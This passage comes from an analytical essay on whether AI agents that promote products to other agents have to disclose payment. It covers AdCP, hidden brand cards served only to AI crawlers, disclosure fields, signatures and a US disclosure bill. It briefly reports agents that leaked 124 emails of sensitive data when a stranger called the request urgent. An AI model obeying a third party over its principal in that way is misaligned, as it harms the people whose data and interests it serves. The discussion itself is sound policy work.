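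The advertising protocols deal mainly with payments by sellers. IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, has a set for agents called AAMP. According to PPC Land's *AAMP 2.3 blocks AI agents from inventing ad prices* (2026), version 2.0 appeared in April and gave agents more kinds of transaction, while version 2.3 mainly made the existing ones more robust. IAB Tech Lab's plans for agents also extend older standards such as OpenRTB, which companies use for automated auctions of advertising space. The businesses in those auctions need to know who is bidding, but that does not mean the reader of the advertisement will find out.

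The Ad Context Protocol, or AdCP, is an open standard that agents use to buy and manage advertising. It launched on 15 October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) launches for advertising automation* (2025). Its messages travel over MCP or A2A. A trade association, AgenticAdvertising.Org, governs the standard. Brands, agencies, publishers and technology providers each form a voting class with equal weight, according to AdCP's code repository. Consumers, whose agents may receive the advertising, have no class of their own.

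AdCP records who is paying. An agent buys advertising by sending a request called `create_media_buy`, which must identify the brand being advertised and the account to be billed. The protocol distinguishes both from the agent that places the order. One of its pricing models is cost per acquisition, in which the advertiser pays for a result such as a sale. The Harbour could therefore use AdCP to buy advertising that it pays for only when someone books a room. The messages would record the hotel's name and the price, but they would pass between the hotel's agent and the company selling the advertising, so the traveller's agent would have no reason to see them.

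### A session with a brand's agent

Sponsored Intelligence is the part of AdCP in which an AI assistant talks to a brand's own agent. It resembles the business-run agents that OpenAI is testing in ChatGPT, but any company can implement it. According to a developers' guide reposted as SkillsMP's *build-si-agent*, the brand's agent supplies the brand's voice and product knowledge and keeps the record of the conversation. The host, which is the company that runs the assistant, is responsible for the user, the user's consent to share their identity, and checkout.

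Suppose the company behind the traveller's assistant acts as a host, and the Harbour runs a brand agent. A session consists of four kinds of request, whose fields AdCP (2026) lists in a reference for software developers dated 11 May:

1. With `si_get_offering`, the host asks about a particular offer. It must send the offer's identifier, and it can add the traveller's request in ordinary words. The Harbour's agent must answer whether the offer is available. It can also return details, matching products and a temporary token that the host can use in the next step.
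2. With `si_initiate_session`, the host opens the conversation. It must send the traveller's intent, an identity object and a key that prevents a repeated request from opening a second session. It can also send the identifiers of an advertising purchase and a placement. The Harbour's agent returns a session number and can include its first reply.
3. With `si_send_message`, the host sends each further message and receives the agent's answer. The answer can include items for the assistant to display, such as a product card, which must have a title and a price.
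4. With `si_terminate_session`, the host ends the conversation and gives one of five reasons, such as the user leaving or the session timing out. If the reason is a purchase, the Harbour's agent returns a checkout address, a token and an expiry time.

None of the field names that AdCP lists for these requests and replies refers to a sponsor, a payer or a disclosure. A disclosure could still be inside a larger object such as `offering` or `response`, whose contents the reference doesn't specify. The reference also doesn't name two optional fields in the reply to `si_get_offering`.

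Scope3's *AI-Native Advertising Surfaces* lists "disclosure requirements" among the subjects that Sponsored Intelligence covers. Scope3 helped found AdCP, so it should know the protocol well, but it also has an interest in promoting it. If the requirement is a mandatory data field in every reply, the host's software can reject replies that lack it. If it is only written guidance, the host has to remember to add a label, and software that checks message formats wouldn't detect a missing one.

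According to AdCP's developer reference, the basic test for these agents covers finding an offer, opening a session, exchanging messages and ending the session cleanly. Disclosure isn't on that list, so a brand's agent could apparently pass without making a disclosure.

The host is unlikely to be deceived, because it chose to call a tool for sponsored conversations, knows which brand it contacted, and may have the identifier of the advertising purchase. The traveller or another agent could be deceived later, when the assistant turns the Harbour's reply into an answer for them. At that point, only the host can reliably add the label, and it may also be earning money from the conversation.

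Some companies already sell sponsored conversations to advertisers through AdCP. In Dappier's "Sponsored Conversations", for example, a publisher's chat window shows a sponsored question, and a person who clicks it starts talking with the brand's agent. That person has at least had a chance to see that the question was sponsored. A buyer's agent that started the same conversation through software would have to learn about the sponsorship from the messages themselves.

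AdCP can already handle compulsory disclosures in ordinary advertisements. According to its release notes, a creative brief, the instructions for making an advertisement, can list each required disclosure with its text, its position, the places where it applies, the regulation behind it and how long it must stay visible. The brief can also specify whether the text must remain throughout or appear only at the start. If the chosen format can't meet these requirements, the software returns an error. A similar rule could require "Sponsored by the Harbour" to accompany every reply in a conversation.

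The protocol also has fields for disclosing how AI was used to make an advertisement, including which tool the advertiser used and how much a human oversaw the work. An advertiser could fill in all of these fields correctly without identifying who paid for the advertisement.

Adding a disclosure field to Sponsored Intelligence should be fairly easy. AdCP 3.0 marked this part of the protocol as experimental, and AdCP's rules allow new fields in experimental parts even in a minor maintenance release. But the field would cover only the Harbour's own agent. The paid travel adviser could earn its 15 per cent under a private contract and answer the traveller's agent without opening a Sponsored Intelligence session.

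### Sponsored cards that only AI agents receive

*Agentic Branded Content* (2026) is a proposal that covers text sellers place where agents will read it. Version 0.1, dated 10 June, describes how a publisher could earn money when an AI agent visits one of its pages. The publisher's server reads the User-Agent, a short text in which a visiting program identifies itself. If the visitor is an AI agent, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, the server asks an outside provider for a "brand card" related to the page's topic and inserts it into the page. A person who opens the same page doesn't receive the card.

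Each card is under 1,000 tokens so that it takes up little of the agent's context. The sample card advertises a Renault hybrid car. It begins with "Brand · Renault", followed by a summary, a list of facts for language models and links to Renault's website. One item in the list, under the heading "Relevance", describes the car as the "most accessible hybrid city car in its segment".

The proposal describes the cards as sponsored, but the sample card doesn't include that word or any statement that Renault paid. Its code marks it as "complementary", a standard web term for secondary material, which could also describe a list of related articles. The label "Brand · Renault" is no clearer than the "Brand Publisher" label that the British advertising regulator found inadequate on Dylon's BuzzFeed article.

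A capable model might still work out that the card is advertising. But, as with the Harbour's paid magazine article, a summary of the page could present the advertiser's claim as the publisher's own opinion. An earlier draft, *Agentic Brand Content* (28 May 2026), described the cards as "usually sponsored". If some cards are unpaid, even an agent that recognises the format can't tell whether a particular brand has paid.

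The proposal also describes an optional file, `abc.txt`, in which a publisher lists the providers that may supply cards for its site and states whether it deals with each one directly or through a reseller. Because the file names providers rather than brands, an agent that read it would learn that the site accepts paid cards from a certain company, but not that Renault had paid for this card.

People don't see the cards, so an ordinary reader is unlikely to notice or complain about a misleading one. Anyone who suspects that a site uses them can check quite easily by requesting the same page twice, once as an ordinary browser and once under the name of a known AI agent. In the June version, the card depends on the page, not on which agent requests it, so the inspector should normally get the same card as other agents. A shopping agent that works through an ordinary browser might identify itself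 as that browser and never receive the card.

### The hotel recommendation as data

The travel adviser's reply to the traveller's agent could be as simple as this:

```json
{
  "recommendation": "The Harbour",
  "reasons": ["thick windows", "short walk to the conference centre"]
}
```

The traveller's agent can't tell from this message whether the Harbour paid the adviser, or even whether the adviser would have mentioned a payment.

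*Agent-Native Ad Disclosure Minimums (v0.1)*, a short proposal for ads that agents deliver, would require six fields: the type of content, a human-readable disclosure, the sponsor, the original source, a link for checking where the message came from, and the intended delivery channel. The proposal's own example omits the required delivery channel. None of the fields covers the terms of the payment.

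The next version of the adviser's message uses three of those fields and adds the speaker, the terms and a statement about the other two hotels. It leaves out the source, the link and the delivery channel for brevity.

```json
{
  "recommendation": "The Harbour",
  "reasons": ["thick windows", "short walk to the conference centre"],
  "speaker": "AI agent",
  "payload_type": "agent_ad",
  "disclosure": "We earn a commission if you book the Harbour.",
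  "sponsor": { "name": "The Harbour", "domain": "harbour.example" },
  "terms": { "basis": "commission per booking", "rate_percent": 15 },
  "other_options": [
    { "name": "The Garden", "payment": "none" },
    { "name": "The Station", "payment": "none" }
  ]
}
```

This disclosure is machine-readable because software can find the sponsor and the rate without interpreting a sentence. The traveller's software could use the rate to calculate the commission. It could also copy the `disclosure` line directly into the final report, so the traveller would receive it even if the language model left it out of its summary. The short proposal requires the text of a disclosure to survive summarising, which the receiving software can guarantee but the sender can't.

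The entries for the Garden and the Station also serve a purpose. If the payment field is compulsory and accepts "none", an adviser with a hidden commission has to either disclose it or write something false, whereas it could omit an optional field without making any statement. A compulsory field also gives unpaid advisers a standard way to state that they have no payment to declare.

This message still works only if the adviser defines payment honestly. A good format would also cover ownership and payments that don't depend on a booking, such as a flat listing fee.

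The *MCP Ad Format Specification v1.0*, by contrast, requires the word "Sponsored", or its equivalent in the user's language, to appear in the text alongside the advertisement. It cites the FTC's Endorsement Guides and Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act as the reason. The advertiser pays only if the assistant's software confirms that it displayed the advertisement. These rules suit a person looking at a screen, but an agent that shops in the background may never display anything.

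The table compares the four formats.

| Format | Version and date | How it marks a promotion | Does the marking reach a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored Intelligence | AdCP 3, field list of 11 May 2026 | The requests belong to a sponsored channel; no listed field is named for disclosure | Depends on the host |
| *Agentic Branded Content* | 0.1, 10 June 2026 | The sample card has the brand's name, without "sponsored" | Only if the agent passes it on |
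| *Agent-Native Ad Disclosure Minimums* | 0.1, undated | Compulsory fields for the type of content, the sponsor and a written disclosure | Required, but depends on the receiving agent |
| *MCP Ad Format Specification* | 1.0 | Compulsory "Sponsored" label in the text | Yes, if the assistant displays the advertisement |

A data field is easier for software to check than a label in the text, and harder to confuse with the surrounding prose. But if an agent passes only the text to its language model, the label will reach the model and the field won't. A message that contains both, like the second version above, works in both cases.

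### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature lets the receiver of a message check who sent it and whether anyone has changed it since. The adviser would keep one key secret and publish a matching public key, for example on its website. Its software would use the secret key to calculate a signature from the exact contents of the message. The traveller's agent would check the signature with the public key. If another agent had changed the commission from 15 per cent to 5 per cent, the check would fail.

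AdCP uses signatures in several places. Version 3.1 requires a brand's agent to sign its answer when it is asked to verify a claim about the brand. The signature covers the brand's web domain, the agent's address, a fingerprint of the request and the period for which the answer is valid, so an impostor can't attach an old answer to a new question.

However, a signature doesn't show that the statement is true or complete. The adviser could validly sign the first version of its message, which doesn't mention the commission, or a version that falsely gives the payment as "none". The traveller's agent would know that the adviser had made the statement, but not whether the Harbour had paid.

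A declaration of "none" becomes less reliable as more paid advisers lie. In the earlier example, half of all advisers earned a hidden commission of three times the value of a good hotel. Suppose every unpaid adviser now declares "none", and so do some of the paid ones. The table gives the chance that the hotel is good when an adviser declares "none" and recommends booking it.

| Share of paid advisers that falsely declare "none" | Share of "none" declarations that are false | Chance the hotel is good |
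|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.88 |
| One in five | 17% | 0.77 |
| Half | 33% | 0.69 |
| All | 50% | 0.63 |

In that example, the agent had another acceptable hotel available and would follow the recommendation only if the chance was above 0.75. It would follow an honest, unpaid adviser if one paid adviser in five lied, but not if half of them did. A signature doesn't change these numbers by itself, but it may make some advisers less willing to lie, because they can't easily disown a signed "none" if the contract with the Harbour later comes to light.

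A signature covers only the exact message that was signed, so it doesn't authenticate another agent's summary of that message. To preserve the evidence, each agent in a chain would have to pass on the original signed message along with its own summary. Bandara and colleagues propose something similar for web content in general, a chain of cryptographic records that would let software check where a text came from and how much a person supervised it. Such a chain could show that a sentence about quiet rooms came from the adviser, but not why the adviser wrote it.

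### Published lists as a cross-check

The advertising industry has dealt with a related problem by publishing lists. Dishonest sellers used to offer advertising space on well-known websites without having the right to sell it. Under a standard called ads.txt, a website now publishes the names of the companies allowed to sell its space. Under a companion standard, sellers.json, the companies that handle those sales publish the names of the sellers they work with. Buyers can compare the lists and avoid sellers the website hasn't authorised.

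Hotels and advisers could do the same with commissions. The Harbour would publish a list of the advisers it pays, and each adviser would publish a list of the businesses that pay it. If both lists showed the relationship, the traveller's agent could be fairly confident it existed. If the Harbour listed the adviser but the adviser had declared "none", the agent would find a contradiction without judging the adviser's tone or motives. If neither company listed the other, the agent would learn very little, since there might be no commission or both companies might be hiding it.

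That last case is more likely with commissions than with advertising space. A newspaper loses money when an impostor sells fake space in its name, so it has reason to keep its list accurate. The Harbour and its adviser both benefit from the hidden commission, so neither has much reason to reveal it. The Garden would like to expose the arrangement, but it doesn't have the contract. Published lists are therefore good for catching a false claim that one of the two companies would deny, but much less useful when both prefer to keep quiet, unless the law requires them to publish and someone checks their accounts.

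AdCP applies the same idea to ownership. A company can list its brands in a file called `brand.json` on its website, and a brand with its own website can publish a file naming its parent company. Under AdCP version 3.1, software should rely on the relationship only if both files confirm it. The traveller's agent could therefore discover that an adviser and the Harbour have the same parent company, even if no commission was paid, as long as the parent lists both businesses and each of them names the parent.

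The system depends on companies being willing to disclose what they own. AdCP's release notes list cases that `brand.json` doesn't cover, including joint ventures with two parents and groups of companies under private-equity owners that prefer not to reveal the connection. If one of those owners had bought both the Harbour and the travel adviser, the traveller's agent could check every published file and find no link between them.

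## Should agents that promote products to other agents have to say so?

The case for requiring disclosure is good when an agent appears to give independent advice but is paid by a seller, and much weaker when an agent openly sells its own company's products. Critics mostly reply that disclosure is the wrong remedy, and that the buyer's own agent should have a legal duty of loyalty. That duty would solve part of the problem, but a loyal agent would still have to judge messages from other companies' agents without knowing who had paid for them.

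Few writers discuss promotion between agents directly. Most of the arguments come from older economic work on sellers who know more than their buyers, and from recent proposals for AI agents that serve their users.

### An open seller and a hidden adviser

Opponents of a disclosure duty are right that a seller's own agent is plainly partisan. When the Harbour's agent praises the hotel's quiet rooms, the source of the claim is clear, and the traveller's agent can look for confirmation elsewhere. A compulsory statement that the message is promotional would add nothing.

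The travel adviser's silence is worse than the hotel agent's because the traveller's agent asked the adviser to judge between three hotels, and the adviser let it treat the answer as disinterested. Bias alone can't explain the difference, since the adviser may well be the less biased of the two. Its silence is wrong even if the Harbour is the best of the three and the traveller loses nothing on this booking, because people who know that an adviser is paid can ask for a second opinion, and the adviser has taken away that choice.

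The traveller relies on the adviser through the agent, much as someone who sends an assistant to a shop relies on what the shopkeeper tells the assistant. The adviser can therefore betray the traveller's trust even if, as its defender could argue, software has no trust to betray.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish a representative, who acts for one principal, from a go-between, who moves between several. They treat the question of whose interests the intermediary advances as separate. In these terms, the adviser is a go-between that advances its own interests. Go-betweens can be respectable (matchmakers are one of the paper's examples), and the problem arises when a buyer mistakes one for a representative. A duty to disclose would therefore require fairly little of the adviser. It would have to be open about its role, but it could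 keep its commission and wouldn't have to serve the traveller.

On this view, an agent's duty to disclose depends on the role it appears to play, regardless of who owns it, so a hotel's agent that poses as a neutral concierge has the same duty as the adviser.

An assistant can still sell very effectively when shoppers know who runs it. According to Owens and Law's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (2026), Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used the company's assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35 per cent more than those who didn't. Some of that gap may exist because keen shoppers are more likely to use the assistant. Whatever the cause, a duty to disclose would hardly change the gap, because Sparky's users already know it belongs to Walmart.

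### What a duty would add

Identical recommendations can deserve very different amounts of trust. In the earlier worked example, a recommendation was strong evidence for the Harbour when the adviser was unpaid, but almost no evidence when the adviser was heavily paid. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) starts from a similar concern and argues that if payment materially influences what an AI system recommends, users should be able to tell that influence apart from what the system would otherwise have produced.

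Honest advisers also need a way to stand out. If agents can't tell an unpaid adviser from a paid one, the unpaid adviser forgoes the €51 and still isn't fully believed, so over time it has a reason to start taking commissions or to close. Economists call this a lemons problem, after used-car markets in which sellers of good cars can't prove their cars are good.

A standard argument against relying on disclosure is that human readers often overlook or misunderstand labels. Software can check a data field every time, with very little computation. However, *The Invisible Editorial Layer* points out that ordinary sponsorship labels need an advertisement to attach to. A commercial instruction can instead affect which hotels the adviser mentions and how warmly it describes each one. A disclosure duty could address this by covering the whole reply. For example, the sentence "We earn a commission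 if you book the Harbour" also gives the traveller's agent a reason to doubt the adviser's faint praise for the Garden.

Finally, no person sees the exchange. When a magazine prints a misleading advertisement, readers can complain and competitors can see what it claims. The adviser's reply to the traveller's agent passes only between the two companies' software, and the adviser can write a different reply for every buyer. Bandara and colleagues argue that an agent acting for a person should have the same access to the web as that person. It seems reasonable to extend this to disclosures. If the adviser would have to tell the traveller about the commission, it should also have to tell the traveller's agent. This is probably the simplest argument for a duty to disclose, and it doesn't depend on how well agents respond to labels.

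### Objections to labels

Pachal (2026), in *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem*, compares asking an AI for product advice to hiring a researcher, whose job includes allowing for commercial motives. Pachal suggests that an AI that can solve very hard mathematical problems can probably judge the commercial intent behind a brand's own list of questions and answers. That is fair for a brand's own page, because the AI can see who wrote it. The argument is weaker for the travel adviser, whose reply doesn't mention its contract with the Harbour and so, unlike a mathematical problem, lacks the information the AI would need.

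Developers could respond by building agents that distrust every outside recommendation. The software that Robinson and colleagues tested did something close to this, and agents using it lost most of the benefit of good advice. General distrust also takes customers away from honest advisers, and it does the most damage where an agent can't check the facts itself.

Labels could also become too common to be informative. Pachal cites a study in which about a quarter of the pages cited by ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews carried a commercial disclosure, and 86 per cent of answers cited at least one such page. If every disclosure reached the user, nearly every shopping answer would have one, and some users might think the AI company itself had been paid. This is a good reason not to pass them all on. The traveller's agent could read forty disclosures and report only the payment behind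 the hotel it booked, naming both the payer and the recipient.

A more serious worry is that labels penalise good products, as they did in the mock shop described earlier. A new hotel could suffer most, because it has few reviews and no well-known name, and may have few ways to get noticed other than paying advisers.

Secrecy is a poor way to help the new hotel, though, because it also helps every bad hotel that pays. The problem is how the receiving agent uses the label, and developers can change that. Until they do, some good sellers would lose bookings under a duty to disclose, and its supporters should count that as a real drawback.

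Dishonest advisers may leave their advice unlabelled. If most paid advisers comply, agents may come to treat unlabelled advice as independent, which would reward those who don't disclose. A compulsory field for declaring payment, which accepts "none" as an answer, reduces this problem as long as few paid advisers lie in it. The objection is therefore strongest where few sellers comply, and it applies fully to articles and web pages that have no such field.

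### Would sellers disclose without a duty?

Some economists would question whether the law needs to require disclosure. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may say nothing, but can't lie. If the seller is silent, a sensible buyer will assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". So the seller's best policy is to state the true number, even if the seller is a monopolist who will never see the customer again.

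Economists call this process unravelling. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman on commission who can withhold facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

The same reasoning could apply to commissions. Suppose four advisers earn commissions of 0, 5, 10 and 15 per cent, and buyers' agents assume that a silent adviser earns the average, 7.5 per cent. The advisers on 0 and 5 per cent gain by disclosing their rates. The average among the silent ones is then 12.5 per cent, so the adviser on 10 per cent discloses too. Buyers' agents can now infer that the remaining adviser earns 15 per cent, so they know all four rates without a law requiring disclosure.

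Neither paper models a hidden payment. In Milgrom's model, the buyer knows that the salesman earns a commission and is missing only facts about the product. The next table compares how well the argument's conditions hold for facts about a hotel and for the adviser's commission.

| Condition | Facts about the hotel | The adviser's commission |
|---|---|---|
| The seller can't get away with lying | Mostly holds; a guest can check the windows | Weak; the adviser and the Harbour hold the contract |
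| Disclosure is cheap | Holds | Holds; one sentence or data field is enough |
| The buyer can tell that something is missing | Holds for standard facts such as price | Weak; there may be no commission to disclose |
| The buyer treats silence as bad news | Depends on how developers build the agent | Doubtful at present |
| The buyer can take in everything relevant | Easier in data fields than in long text | The same |
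| The buyer can respond by degrees | Limited; the agent books the hotel or doesn't | Limited in the same way |

Unravelling has to start with the adviser that has the best news to disclose, which here is that nobody pays it. This is very hard to prove, because an adviser has no equivalent of the apple seller's open box to show that a contract doesn't exist. If paid advisers can safely make the same claim, it stops being informative and unravelling never starts. Even supporters of voluntary disclosure therefore need strong penalties for false statements.

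The argument also needs sceptical buyers. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports that people have repeatedly struggled with this kind of strategic reasoning in laboratory experiments on markets for expert advice and services, and suggests that AI agents could form better expectations. However, the agents in Robinson and colleagues' tests showed little scepticism. Unravelling also requires sellers to have a reason to disclose, but a seller that expects agents to penalise a label more than silence has a good reason to stay silent.

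Limited attention can stop the process as well. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. An adviser with room for two sentences about the Harbour would mention the windows and the short walk, and would leave out a commission unless the message format had a place for it.

The last condition is less obvious. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) finds that when a buyer has only a few possible actions, voluntary disclosure can leave many bad cases hidden among the good ones. Suppose one adviser in six earns the large commission from the earlier example, and none discloses anything. If an adviser recommends the Harbour, there is a 77 per cent chance that it is good, just above the 75 per cent the agent needs to prefer it to its other acceptable hotel, so the agent books it. The unpaid advisers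 gain nothing by saying they are unpaid, because the agent already follows their advice, so the paid one stays hidden. When the advice comes from the paid one, the traveller gives up a hotel worth 0.5 for one worth about 0 on average.

Agents can strengthen the case for voluntary disclosure by asking advisers whether they are paid. Grossman notes that a buyer who wants only a few specific facts can ask for them. The traveller's agent could ask every adviser, "Does anyone pay you if we book one of these hotels?" Refusing to answer is a much clearer signal than never mentioning the subject, and a false "no" is a lie that a court can examine. Asking takes an agent almost no effort, so developers could add the question now. It won't work for a magazine article, which can't answer, or for an adviser whose model has no information about its operator's contracts.

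A guarantee could sometimes replace disclosure. Grossman shows that when quality is hard to verify but failure is easy to observe, a full warranty can protect the buyer. If the adviser promised to cover all of the traveller's loss from a noisy room, the traveller's agent would have less reason to care who paid for the recommendation. That could work for noise, which a guest can measure, but it would be harder to write a guarantee that the Harbour suits this traveller better than the Garden.

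Grossman also warns that a law requiring sellers to disclose every material fact may lead them, for fear of lawsuits, to disclose so much that the important facts get lost. This is a good argument for a narrow duty to disclose who pays and on what basis. Grossman urges "extreme caution" about drawing policy from the theory, because the result fails when disclosure is costly.

Sellers aren't disclosing consistently so far. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examined paid items in the replies that agents receive from tools connected through MCP, and checked each item for five elements of disclosure based on the EU's Digital Services Act and FTC guidance. Of 6,499 advertisements, 42.2 per cent had none of the five. Each tool's disclosure also stayed the same whatever the agent was looking for, which suggests that operators use a fixed template rather than deciding what each buyer needs to know. The tools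 are real services that supply paid recommendations to agents, though they don't advise them in conversation.

### Should the buyer's agent owe loyalty instead?

Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that disclosure has some value but argue that it "fails to resolve the underlying problem". A disclosure helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and who have an alternative. A person who delegates a purchase may never see the options the agent rejected.

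They would instead put a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, since software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages. These companies would have to avoid steering users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agreed to more, and would need the user's consent before some high-stakes actions. They would still have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.

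Others also argue that agents should be loyal to their users. Owens and Law, of the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative, say that an AI travel agent, for example, should find the cheapest suitable flight, not the one that pays its maker the largest kickback. They expect companies to object that nobody understands AI models well enough to guarantee loyalty, and reply that this would be a reason not to release such agents. Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* proposes a duty of loyalty that would ban kickbacks outright in some, but not all, relationships between users and AI systems.

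Kapoor and colleagues want people to have "agent advocates", which are agents that users control themselves. They expect the large platforms to build "platform agents" that favour the platforms' or advertisers' products. An agent advocate could instead run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. To make such agents possible, they call for public access to computing power and capable models, open technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from blocking rival agents.

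An agent loyal to the traveller would fix several problems that a disclosure duty on the adviser can't. It wouldn't secretly favour a hotel that paid the agent's maker. It would ask advisers about payments, look for a second opinion, and tell the traveller about a commission that mattered to the booking. A duty on advisers also works much better when buyers' agents are loyal, because a disclosure is useless to the traveller if their agent discards it.

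A loyal agent can still lack the information it needs, though. Suppose the traveller's agent has no conflict of interest and does its best. It asks the adviser, receives a convincing recommendation and books the Harbour, not knowing that the advice was paid for.

The proposed duties would often not cover the adviser either. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with regulated sectors such as finance and healthcare, and they limit their duties to agents that act with authority delegated by a user, whereas the adviser only answered a question. A legislature could extend the duty of loyalty to anyone who gives advice, but a duty strong enough to ban kickbacks would stop the adviser from taking the €51, and it would probably have to charge for its advice instead. Some travellers would prefer free advice with the commission stated, which a disclosure duty would allow.

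Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, call the problem of outside messages swaying an agent "third-party capture". A human agent who favours the other side usually gets something in return, such as a bribe or the promise of future business. An AI agent can do the same damage without any such reward, because it processes its user's instructions and a stranger's message through the same reasoning. In one case they describe, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than their owner called the request urgent.

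Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring an agent's loyalty is "far from solved", and that agent advocates don't address problems arising from interactions between many agents. They suggest two kinds of infrastructure to help. Credentials would show what an agent can do and who is accountable for it, and could certify that it has a duty to its principal. Clearinghouses would be independent servers that handle transactions between agents, check for manipulation, and provide a remedy when something goes wrong.

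A credential showing whom an agent serves is a form of disclosure, so the two approaches overlap here too. But a credential showing only that the adviser belongs to a travel company doesn't reveal the Harbour's commission. A clearinghouse reading the adviser's reply would have the same difficulty as the traveller's agent, because the reply doesn't mention the payment. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* calls for designers to get communication between agents right and for the protocols involved to be transparent.

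Loyalty is also harder to check than disclosure. To show that an agent was disloyal, an investigator has to establish what a loyal one would have chosen. The agent's own explanation may not show this, because Cheong and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. To check a disclosure, the investigator needs only the adviser's message and its contract with the Harbour, although the contract may be hard to get.

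### Where the positions part

Supporters of a duty to disclose expect buyers' agents to use the information well, while critics expect them to overreact to a label or ignore it. Language models responded fairly sensibly to stated referral bonuses in Wu and colleagues' tests, which favours the supporters, but the penalty on randomly labelled products favours the critics. An experiment like the one outlined earlier, in which an adviser discloses its commission, would test both expectations directly.

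People also disagree about whether market pressure would be enough. The 42.2 per cent figure is evidence that it would not be, but it comes from a young market, and sellers might behave differently if agents routinely asked about payment. *Ads for Agents* found that the operators of individual tools place most of the advertisements, so a voluntary industry standard would have to reach every operator and would be harder to establish than if a few advertising networks placed most of them. That makes a legal duty more attractive, but the number of operators would also make it harder to enforce.

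The case for preferring loyalty depends largely on whether a well-built agent can protect its user without the other side's cooperation. The tests so far suggest that it can when it can check the facts itself, as in a comparison of four listings. They give much less reason for confidence when the agent is asking because it can't check the facts.

Experiments can't settle the remaining disagreement, because it is partly moral. People who care only about results will oppose a duty to disclose if labelled recommendations lead to worse bookings. Others, who think the traveller is entitled to know who paid for the advice, will want disclosure anyway and will ask developers to build agents that use it better.

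## How would a disclosure duty be written and enforced?

A workable duty would apply mainly to the company that operates the promoting agent, and would require it to disclose, in a form software can read, who is paying for the promotion. The main American bill on paid AI recommendations would require something similar of large consumer chatbots, but it is written for people looking at a screen, and many messages between agents fall outside it or may do so. Investigators would need contracts and payment records to enforce the duty, because messages alone rarely reveal a payment.

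### The AI Advertising Disclosure Act

Representative Seth Magaziner introduced the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 24 August. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it as H.R. 10146, co-sponsored by Eleanor Holmes Norton and referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. It seems to have gone no further. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Magaziner would probably have to reintroduce it.

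The bill would require the operator of an AI tool to make a disclosure when a response:

1. mentions or recommends a product under a commercial arrangement, even if the user didn't ask for a recommendation;
2. gives general advice that such an arrangement has influenced, including by ranking brands or leaving some out;
3. draws on instructions, retrieved sources or training data that a third party provided or funded under such an arrangement; or
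4. contains an affiliate link or referral code.

The second trigger is unusually broad. If the Harbour paid the travel adviser to describe the waterfront as the only quiet part of Lisbon, the adviser would have to disclose the payment even if it never named the hotel.

The disclosure must be in plain language and "visible without scrolling", and it must appear with or before the content it concerns. It must identify the kind of relationship, such as a paid promotion or an affiliate partnership, but the bill doesn't explicitly require the payer's name or the rate. The disclosure must also remain if someone saves, exports or shares the conversation.

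Operators would have to maintain an internal, real-time registry of the commercial arrangements that influence their tools' responses. Users could ask during a conversation whether one of these arrangements had influenced any response they received. According to *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (Office of Rep. Seth Magaziner, 2026), companies also couldn't instruct an AI to deny a commercial relationship when someone asks directly.

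A violation would count as breaking an FTC rule, so the agency could seek civil penalties. State attorneys general and anyone injured by the violation could also sue. An injured person could claim their actual loss or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater, and a court could triple that amount if the operator acted knowingly. A traveller who had paid €20 too much for a room might then think it worth suing, especially since a losing operator would also pay the traveller's legal fees.

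The bill's definition of a commercial arrangement could undermine much of this, because it covers only an exchange of money, data or other benefits "that influences the content of an AI-generated response". The adviser could argue that it would have recommended the Harbour anyway, so its 15 per cent commission isn't a commercial arrangement and needn't be disclosed. The FTC's existing guides avoid this problem because their test is whether a connection might affect how much weight people give a recommendation. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model text from an American privacy group, also avoids it by defining an advertisement as promotional material displayed in exchange for money or something else of value.

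### Four test cases

Magaziner's bill would mostly leave out the Harbour's own agent. A hotel selling its own rooms hasn't paid anyone else for a recommendation, and few hotels have an agent with more than 50,000 monthly users, the bill's threshold. This is reasonable for an agent with the hotel's name, but the bill would also leave out one called "Lisbon Stay Concierge", which doesn't name the hotel. The bill could cover the agent if a software company ran it, because the hotel would then be a third party supplying instructions under a contract.

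The paid travel adviser is the bill's central case as long as people use it directly. If the traveller's agent does the asking, three phrases cause trouble:

- **"Consumer-facing use".** An adviser that answers only agents could argue that it doesn't face consumers. If people use it as well, the bill may cover all its replies, since the duty applies to "the response of a covered tool" without specifying who asked. An operator could avoid this by offering agents a separate service.
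- **"50,000 monthly active users".** The bill doesn't define a user. If an assistant company sends the adviser questions from two million travellers through one account, the adviser could have one user or two million.
- **"Visible without scrolling".** A data message has no screen. The bill would order the FTC to write detailed regulations within 180 days, and these could accept a data field instead. But the FTC couldn't use them to cover an operator that the statute itself leaves out.

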